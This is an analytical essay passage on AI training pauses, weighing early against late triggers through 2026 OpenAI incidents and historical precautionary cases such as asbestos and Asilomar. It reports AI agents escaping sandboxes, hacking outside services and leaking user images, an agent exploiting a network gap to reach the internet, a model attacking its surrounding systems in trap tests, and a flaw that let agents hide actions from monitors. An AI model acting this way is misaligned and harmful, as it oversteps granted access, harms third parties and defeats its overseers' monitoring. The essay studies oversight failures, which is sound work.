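In August, Fortune reported that the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. By late September, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). In some, agents had leaked private images from ChatGPT users. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*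 (2026).

The first harm was small enough to learn from, but OpenAI didn't know how much harm there had been when it decided how long to pause. If it had based the length of the pause on the known damage, it would have used a figure that kept rising for three months.

### The summer pause and its price

OpenAI first stopped running its advanced models on research machines where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored more limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. In late July it began a two-week halt in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It also locked away the weights of the research model behind the break-in. OpenAI says this "did not halt all research".

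OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. But the dates suggest that the pause itself was a reaction to Hugging Face, a case of confirmed harm, because it began in late July, before test results caused alarm about Astra in the first week of August. The doubt about Astra then gave OpenAI another reason to keep its largest run on hold.

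OpenAI gave no figures for any of this and mentioned only "great cost and delays to frontier research". The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it covers, so a fixed supply of chips can do only about 83% as much monitored work as before (1 ÷ 1.2). Over a year, that is like stopping the work for almost nine weeks, more than four times as long as the two-week pause. The overhead varies a lot between types of work, and OpenAI can buy more chips, but the estimate suggests that the safeguards needed to end a short pause may delay research more than the pause itself.

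Those safeguards might have prevented the break-in. According to Business Today, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded activity through its new monitoring system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The test favored the new system because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved its monitors.

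*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an outside critique, argues that reasonable monitoring of the kind OpenAI already used on customers' traffic would have caught the agents. It adds that during training the models had been probing their surroundings and contacting each other increasingly often, which "was not that hidden". If the critic is right, OpenAI could have avoided both the harm and the pause by applying that monitoring to the agents.

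### Astra

OpenAI's framework gives two ways for a model to be Critical in cybersecurity. Heron met the first by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out, from start to finish, a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

In early August, Astra did so well in a few days of tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out either. The company reached that conclusion on the evening of 6 August and announced it the next day. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. It monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training and testing, and planned to bring in government agencies and outside safety organizations to test the model. When it moved work to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety research, so other work was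 probably delayed more.

Fortune reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached Critical. OpenAI made only a partial pause, which the error-cost formula can justify on much weaker evidence than a full one.

OpenAI next tested whether Astra could find new flaws or only exploit known ones. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of exercises built on known flaws, but solutions might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text, and it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

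Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical.

By OpenAI's account, the early alarm was right about the capability. The definition requires either attacks on "many" critical systems or a complete attack from a general goal. OpenAI's published results are narrower than that, so outsiders have to trust its judgment of the remaining evidence. A company has some reason not to exaggerate a rating that restricts its own product, though a reputation for having a very powerful product can also be good advertising.

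One correct alarm is weak evidence that the next will be correct. Even if only 1 alarm in 20 were correct, a developer's first alarm would have a 5% chance of being correct. The precautionary ratings that Anthropic and OpenAI gave their models for biology in 2025 have not been clearly confirmed or refuted. Hacking may simply be the area where an early alarm is easiest to check.

The confirmation on 1 September did not stop any further work. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run four days earlier, and it announced the Critical rating together with its plans to release the model. This shows that OpenAI interprets its threshold as allowing a model at the highest level of danger to go on sale once the company judges the safeguards sufficient.

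### The terms of Astra's release

OpenAI planned to give most customers a version of Astra with tight limits on hacking. A program called Daybreak Blue would later give more users access to the advanced functions for defensive work, beyond the first testers. Accounts that OpenAI considered higher-risk would get more refusals. A monitor would watch for unauthorized actions by the model itself. In ChatGPT, it might pause a task and prompt the user to review the next step, while a task running through another company's software would stop.

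OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work to fix their own security weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The safeguards might also interrupt tasks unrelated to security. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that limits on a model would get in the way of legitimate work. But a developer can easily loosen this kind of restriction for trusted users, which makes it much easier to correct than a halt in training.

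The break-in gave OpenAI better evidence about Astra's behavior. The company turned the hardest exercises from the July test into a trap, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. In a second test, Astra never tried to get around a safety check that had just rejected one of its actions.

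Nobody had such a test before July, so OpenAI learned something from the first harm that it could apply to a more capable model. But the result is weaker than it looks, because Astra may have recognized the test and because OpenAI had published a lot about the incident before releasing these figures.

### The second escape

On 20 September, another agent in training got onto the internet. Its task was to find obscure information using only stored web pages. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent a public chatbot a test question about France, followed by 18 requests for help, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

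Asking a chatbot for help does little damage, but OpenAI stopped more of its work in response than it had after the confirmed harm in July. It halted the affected training run, then all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It did so because its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". That assumption had proved false, so the company no longer had a good argument that the work was safe, which is potential danger in the strict sense.

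The new monitoring worked better than the new barriers. Business Today reports that the monitoring flagged the September escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, the agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before an alarm led OpenAI to them. But in September an automatic cut-off failed, and staff took two and a half hours after the alert to stop the agent by hand.

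In August OpenAI had set a deadline for such cases. When the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule is a small early trigger, since staff are expected to pause even if they are still unsure whether the alert is real. If the September alert was of this kind, the staff missed the deadline by two hours.

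Kahn concludes that the security improvements OpenAI had made since July were insufficient. He is right about containment, since an agent got out 23 days after the largest run resumed, even though the company had hardened its research systems over the summer and attacked them itself to look for weaknesses. The summer pause may have ended too early, though the company might have missed the same gap in a longer one.

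### Eleven days

This time OpenAI decided to resume only after validating that it had closed the gap and carrying out further attacks on its own systems. It met both conditions on 1 October and restarted training without internet access, 11 days after the escape, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The wider halt was probably a little shorter than 11 days, because OpenAI decided on it after stopping the first run.

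During part of the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research systems. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and reported flaws in third-party software to its maintainers. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so outsiders benefited too. OpenAI says it found no trivial way for agents to reach the internet without being detected by its monitors.

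Supporters of an early pause can cite these repairs as an example of what a developer can learn by waiting. OpenAI might have been able to do some of the work without a halt, since it now runs such attacks continuously alongside training. But if it had kept training while it searched, its models would have been running behind barriers that other agents could already get through.

The main loss that OpenAI disclosed was the model that had escaped. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that the company decided not to resume training it, even though the training had correctly penalized the model's behavior. OpenAI has not had to show outsiders that every repair works. METR and Redwood announced on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions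 from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### Models held back or withdrawn

On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. Persistence had also contributed to the trouble in July, when agents kept working on impossible exercises and took increasing risks.

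Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date. A good result for one version evidently doesn't carry over to the next, even when they share a name. The delay came at an awkward time, a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited the delay as an example of the company slowing down to meet its safety standards. But outsiders can't tell from Jain's phrase how far short the model fell, or whether the bar was in place before the tests.

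Anthropic's main restriction of the year was on access to Claude Mythos, which it gave only a limited release in April. The UK's AI Security Institute confirmed the model's advance in autonomous hacking. A limited release can keep a dangerous tool away from most criminals while defenders prepare.

In August, Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevent the misaligned behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by then, both Anthropic's and Meta's systems had been involved in security incidents, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. In Meta's case, a model still in development hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its environment. Other developers therefore had evidence of their own, but they did not announce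 a similar pause that August.

The US government's June order to disable Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the only case in which someone other than the developer made the decision. The shutdown lasted a month at most. Such a quick return is consistent with either a false alarm or a real danger that Anthropic had fixed. To tell which, one would need to know what evidence the government had and why it allowed the models back.

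### Alarms that nobody hears about

Most of what outsiders know about these pauses comes from OpenAI, which made them and decided what to test, when to stop and what to publish. That can badly distort the record. Suppose developers had 20 alarms in a year and 4 were correct. If they announced all 4 but only 2 of the 16 false ones, the public would hear about 6 alarms and two thirds would be correct, when the true share was one in five.

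The record could also be biased the other way, because a developer that ignored a warning and kept quiet about the resulting harm would not appear in it. The early signs at OpenAI in May became public only because a large break-in led to an investigation. Nobody can work out from four or five announced cases how often an early trigger would stop a safe model or a late trigger would miss a dangerous one.

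There is also no comparison group. OpenAI might have had another break-in in August if it had kept training, or it might have fixed its systems just as fast with the models still running. Security improved after both pauses, but the company also redirected staff, bought more monitoring and changed how it trains its models, and any of these could have caused the improvement.

The cases provide even less evidence about larger pauses. All of OpenAI's training halts were partial or brief, and Axios noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Nobody has seen how customers, investors and rivals would respond if a leading developer halted all its training for six months. Almost all of the evidence also comes from incidents of hacking and of agents breaking rules.

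Even the account of the September incident may be incomplete. Transluce, an independent AI research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about it when Kahn's article appeared on 26 September, five days before training resumed.

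## How early and late restrictions turned out in other technologies

Health and environmental regulators have been deciding whether to act on early warnings for more than a century, much longer than OpenAI has. Their record gives some evidence of how often early alarms are false and how much harm late action does.

### How many alarms were false

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tried to count the false alarms. They searched for phrases such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm, most of them from a few books and articles.

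They accepted a case only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk didn't exist. Two of them updated the work for the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). In that chapter, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, sort the 88 cases as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
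|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. But the sample includes only cases that somebody had disputed, so 4 out of 88 is not a false-alarm rate. The result also depends on the 32 undecided cases. If we count only real risks and false alarms, 4 of 32 were false, or one in eight. If all the undecided risks also turned out not to exist, 36 of 64 would be false, or more than half.

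Some of the 28 "real" risks are doubtful too. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the original review counted risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, it treated an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the risks from dioxin were real. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, complained in an article on Cambridge Network that the definition excludes any scare on which regulators didn't act. It also thought it indefensible to list genetically modified crops as undecided.

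Hansen and Tickner suggest that the count of false alarms is low partly because regulators in the United States and Europe have to complete so many legal steps that they rarely act quickly on uncertain hazards. Pausing AI development over possible danger would mean acting on weaker evidence than most of these regulators had, so it would probably produce more false alarms.

The sociologist Allan Mazur checked how 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 had turned out. An earlier researcher had collected the cases, which were not drawn from complaints about overreaction. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (about 42%) mistaken. Warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than from a government agency or a campaign group. Heavily promoted warnings were right about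 as often as others.

If AI warnings were as reliable as the ones Mazur studied, the error-cost formula would support acting on them even if a false alarm were as bad as a missed danger. But his sample includes only warnings that became public controversies, and a worrying score on a company's internal test may be much weaker evidence.

### What the accepted false alarms cost

The worst of the four false alarms was over swine flu. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new flu virus that resembled the one that caused the 1918–1919 pandemic. In March, President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the program over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases,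 including six deaths.

The program and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $225 million. Flu pandemics had cost the United States $7 billion in 1957 and $3.9 billion in 1968. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, the program was worth paying for at any chance of a pandemic above about 3% to 6%. Hansen and Tickner think the decision wasn't obviously wrong, even with hindsight.

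One government adviser, worried about taking a precaution that couldn't be reversed, had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. That would have avoided the injuries, but the director of the Center for Disease Control thought that distributing the vaccine would then take too long. In 1957, only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before massive outbreaks began.

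The other three false alarms did less damage, but two lasted much longer. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a plant disease to destroy much of the harvest. In 1977 the government required a warning on products containing saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats. The warning stayed until 2000, and scientists now generally agree that saccharin doesn't cause bladder cancer in people. Regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and didn't allow the irradiation of spices until 1983, two years after a World Health Organization review found irradiated food safe.

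Hansen and Tickner argue that regulators can catch over-regulation quickly. That was true of swine flu, where it took one winter, but not of saccharin or irradiation.

### Recombinant DNA

The best-known research pause in biology also seems to have been largely a false alarm, and to have done fairly little harm. It concerned recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study written partly to draw lessons for AI, begins in 1972, when Paul Berg's group at Stanford made such a molecule using DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals. Some biologists feared that bacteria carrying such DNA could escape and spread disease.

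On 26 July 1974, Berg and other scientists published a letter asking their colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts. One was giving bacteria resistance genes that their species didn't already have. The other was linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Nobody had been hurt, and nobody had shown whether the experiments were safe. Although there was evidence only of potential danger, scientists "universally observed" the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

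In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided, though not unanimously, that recombinant DNA research should resume under strict rules. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the conference statement, gives ignorance of the risks as the reason for caution. It divides experiments into four levels of risk and sets safeguards for each. The lowest level required laboratory coats and no eating at the bench, while the highest required airlocks, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, and a shower on the way out.

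For riskier experiments, the statement also required bacteria and viruses that could barely multiply outside the laboratory. It put off a few kinds of work altogether, such as cloning DNA that contained toxin genes. The safeguards were to be strictest at the start and change as scientists learned more. Work could resume without proof that the whole field was safe, which is largely why the moratorium lasted only seven months.

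Twenty years later, Berg and Singer (1995) reported that scientists had done millions of experiments without incident and that nobody had documented a hazard to public health. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) calls the fears of 1975 "greatly overstated". The safeguards may have prevented some accidents, but the good record continued after regulators loosened the rules.

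The moratorium stopped two kinds of experiment for seven months. The rules that followed delayed some work, especially on animal viruses, for several more years. These delays were a loss, but the field still produced human insulin and new vaccines.

### Harm done by caution

Critics of the precautionary principle have stronger examples than saccharin. A Hoover Institution article argues that precaution has caused deaths, citing environmentalists' campaign against chlorine, which makes drinking water safe. The harm from restricting nuclear power is easier to measure.

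Hansen and Tickner don't count nuclear power as a false alarm, because accidents and radioactive waste are real dangers. They add that American utilities were already giving up on it for financial reasons. By late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants and canceled nine.

Germany is a clearer case of precaution. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, its government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors within months. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, estimates how the country's power plants would have run without the closures. It finds that coal plants and imports mostly replaced the lost electricity. An earlier version of the paper put the extra deaths from air pollution at about 1,100 a year. The 2022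 version puts the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from such deaths.

The German reactor closures cannot count as a false alarm under Hansen and Tickner's definition, because the danger from reactors was real. The harm came from what replaced the reactors. A count of false alarms therefore leaves out cases in which regulators were right about the danger but still made things worse. A pause in AI development could also make things worse if customers moved to a less careful company's model.

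### Asbestos

In *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, drew attention to the harm the dust was doing to workers. In 1930 a British government study found that about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-term workers had a much higher risk of lung cancer, and in 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Britain didn't complete its ban until 1999.

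The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. According to a Dutch estimate cited in the agency's report, a ban in 1965, when the link to mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. It would also have saved about €19 billion in cleanup and compensation.

Asbestos had already caused confirmed harm by 1930, more than 60 years before the Dutch ban. Even a trigger set at confirmed harm would have restricted it decades earlier, if anyone had enforced it. So although these figures seem to strongly support acting on potential danger, they are better evidence against ignoring a trigger than against setting one late.

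The agency has a plausible explanation for such delays. The costs of prevention are usually tangible and short-term, and it is clear who will pay them, while the harm from inaction is usually spread out and arrives later. With asbestos, a worker might fall ill decades after breathing the dust.

Daniel Steel argues from this history that policymakers should lean toward caution, because long and damaging delays have been common in environmental policy while rushed and seriously harmful regulation has been rare. Boyer (2019), reviewing Steel's book, finds the general case convincing but notes that the history supports it only for health and environmental catastrophes with a plausible mechanism. An engineered pandemic fits that description fairly well, but an AI system that escapes its developers' control has fewer precedents.

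### The pause on virus research

Sometimes nobody can tell afterward whether a pause was a mistake. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had several accidents, one of which may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax.

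On 17 October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread among mammals. Ferret experiments had confirmed that researchers could make such viruses, and laboratory accidents had shown that even good laboratories make mistakes, but no altered virus had caused an outbreak. The pause initially stopped about 20 projects, and officials later exempted about half of them.

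The pause was supposed to last while experts reviewed the risks. A government advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016, but the pause continued for another 19 months, until the government replaced it on 19 December 2017 with a case-by-case review before funding. Only a handful of projects went through that review in the next few years.

One project showed how much a trigger depends on who enforces it. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) decided that the pause didn't cover work on bat coronaviruses by EcoHealth Alliance, a research nonprofit, and its partners in Wuhan. But it required the researchers to stop and report immediately if an altered virus grew more than 10 times as well as the original. In October 2021, NIH said that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker than those infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this right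 away. EcoHealth disputed that. NIH also said the viruses in the project were too distantly related to the one behind COVID-19 to have become it.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered another pause in funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. More than ten years after the first pause, scientists still disagree about whether such experiments help prevent pandemics or make them more likely. The first pause may have prevented an accident or delayed useful knowledge. No outbreak came from the paused projects, which is consistent with either possibility.

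### Mirror bacteria

The warning that came earliest relative to its danger was *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024. In it, 38 scientists called for researchers not to create mirror bacteria. Nobody had made one, and the scientists thought doing so would take at least another decade.

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. The immune systems of people, animals and plants recognize many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. If it could find enough food that has no handedness, it might spread with little to stop it.

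The scientists think nobody should create mirror life, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of them had been working toward mirror cells themselves.

The scientists' proposal not to create mirror bacteria sets the trigger about as early as possible, but it is also easy to accept, because nobody has to withdraw a product or stop using an existing organism. The scientists also supported continued research on individual mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs. If they are wrong about the danger, the main loss is whatever mirror bacteria might have been good for, such as making those drugs cheaply. If they are right, it would be a mistake to wait until someone shows that mirror bacteria can be made, since the proof would be a living mirror bacterium. Researchers can test parts of the argument more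 safely, for example by checking how immune cells respond to mirror proteins.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The cases differ from frontier AI in ways that affect how well a pause would work:

| Case | Who had to stop | Money at stake at the time | Could anyone test the danger on a small scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Mostly academic laboratories | Little | Yes, in sealed laboratories |
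| Virus research | Groups with US funding | Research grants | Only by making dangerous viruses |
| Asbestos | A worldwide industry | A great deal | Yes, but the diseases took decades to appear |
| Mirror bacteria | A few laboratories | Almost none | Only with separate molecules |
| Frontier AI | A few companies in rival countries | A great deal | Fairly well for hacking, poorly for biological weapons |

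In terms of the money at stake, AI looks most like asbestos. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that recombinant DNA had no practical applications yet, so the scientists who stopped work had no customers to lose. Private biotechnology companies later followed the government's rules voluntarily, as Imperiale and Casadevall note, but those rules set conditions on the work rather than banning it. Asilomar is therefore not good evidence that AI companies would observe a voluntary moratorium.

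The small number of leading AI developers is more encouraging. Biologists also managed without a single set of international rules. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that in 1976 the European Molecular Biology Organization left each country to choose between the American and British systems. But those countries weren't racing each other for military or economic dominance, and a laboratory under the looser rules gained only a small advantage.

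A halt in AI training may be easier to verify than the DNA moratorium was, because the largest training runs need so many chips that they are much harder to hide than a flask of bacteria. A halt in companies' internal use of a model may be harder to verify. A biologist could have broken the moratorium unnoticed in an ordinary laboratory but would have gained little without publishing the result, whereas a company can benefit from secretly using a forbidden model without publishing anything.

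AI also changes faster. The DNA moratorium lasted seven months, while OpenAI went from its first High model in cybersecurity to a possibly Critical one in about six months. A pause of the same length would take up a larger part of AI's development and probably be more expensive. Waiting is also more dangerous, because AI can change while regulators decide, whereas the properties of asbestos stayed the same during the decades they took to act on it.

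Asilomar's success also depended on being able to study the danger safely. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, a scientist who attended, asking how anyone could discover the truth without experimenting and taking at least some risk. In the late 1970s, American researchers limited the risk by using weakened bacteria in a high-security laboratory. They put DNA from a mouse virus into the bacteria and gave them to mice, which hardly ever became infected. Results like this helped justify looser rules.

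AI developers have tried something similar with isolated test environments, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from one. Developers don't yet have a good equivalent of bacteria that die outside the laboratory.

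## How to write a trigger that is kept

The biologists who observed the DNA moratorium had no customers to lose, but an AI company that reaches its own trigger may have a product almost ready to sell and rivals a few months behind. The company usually wrote the trigger and can rewrite it. People who want an early trigger and people who want a late one therefore both worry that the company will weaken or abandon it just when it should force a pause. Anthropic, for example, dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not, before it reached the levels that might have required a pause.

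### How far company thresholds have moved

According to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds "only to move the goalposts" under competitive pressure. That figure probably comes from METR's comparison of 12 policies, which found capability thresholds in nine of them but didn't find that all nine companies had moved them.

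A smaller number has better support. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The reviewers also used the phrase "moving the goalposts".

The most detailed evidence is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of company safety frameworks. It found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the revisions, companies left out 64% of the material changes, or 30% if a vague mention counts as disclosure. They left out weakenings more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%).

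These figures probably make the companies look somewhat worse than they are. Zhu counts a change that strengthens a commitment in one way and weakens it in another as a weakening. An AI model did the first round of coding, and nobody repeated it independently by hand. Zhu also gives a dropped duty to pause the same weight as a dropped duty to publish a summary. Still, only a very large error could turn 75% into an even split.

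Readers can miss a change even when a company has disclosed it. When Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, its main version history didn't mention the change. A marked-up PDF linked from the same page did, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* acknowledged in a correction.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes a good case for thresholds that change. He compares early commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases to find out what is wrong with it. Waiting for a mature science of AI risk could take decades, so he prefers vague commitments now, with frequent revisions. He suggests that critics check whether companies list their open questions and eventually resolve them.

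Karnofsky's argument supports revising a threshold because somebody has learned something, not because a model is about to cross it. An outsider often can't tell which reason is behind a revision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, the month it announced that Astra might be Critical. The timing looks bad, but OpenAI was also tightening its controls that month. A company could avoid much of the suspicion by applying stricter rules at once and looser ones only to models it hasn't started training.

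### Wording that leaves a way out

A company can keep developing without moving a threshold if the wording never required it to stop. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

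Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they write about pausing, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can keep its promise without pausing. The grades measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI paused some work in 2026, and a company with a much stricter policy than OpenAI's could ignore it.

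Some frameworks also let a developer weaken its rules if a rival is less careful. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The reasoning behind such clauses is sound but incomplete. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that one company's safety measures are less effective if others don't adopt similar ones. But Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, standards can fall across the whole industry.

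A narrower exception would do less damage. It could apply only to limits on release, leaving the rules for training and internal use in place, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make a company's own agents any safer to run.

Some supporters of an early trigger have proposed a different remedy, the *retroactive* if-then commitment. They ask what someone in 2020 would have named as a reason to stop, such as an AI system that seems to deceive its developers or feigns agreement with their aims. Models have since done things like this, or come close. Companies should therefore act as if they had made the promise, these supporters argue, and pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and the companies have put them in place. On this view, a model that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to pause, even if it didn't strictly meet the condition.

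One advantage of the proposal is that nobody in 2020 had a 2026 product to protect. But people who imagine today what they would have promised in 2020 already know what models have done since, so they can choose a condition that models have already met. Someone in 2020 might also have named a condition that turned out to be harmless. A pause that lasts until safety researchers agree could last a very long time. It would be fairer to hold companies to thresholds they actually published, such as those in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

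### What to measure

A trigger is harder to argue away when two people looking at the same result would have to agree on whether the system has met it. Most company triggers fail this test. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed replacing such words with a number by basing thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of 22 November by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains the idea. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. They then use other methods to draw out the abilities that pretraining has produced. Pachocki thinks the surprising new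 abilities mostly come from pretraining, so he would track how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

OpenAI reports log-perplexity, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual in this field, the scores convert into typical probabilities as follows:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
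|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

He proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. This would be an early trigger, since nobody would have to show that a model beyond the limit was dangerous. But he did not name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

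Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity. Companies use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't measure progress made after pretraining, including the gains from having models reason step by step. And nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some text is unpredictable.

The missing floor, meaning the lowest possible score, matters more as models improve. If the floor is 0.60, the step from 0.99 to 0.91 closed about a fifth of the distance to it, and a step from 0.70 to 0.68 would do the same. A drop of 0.02 could represent as much progress as a drop of 0.08 once did, so a limit that was wrong by 0.02 could let a whole generation of models through.

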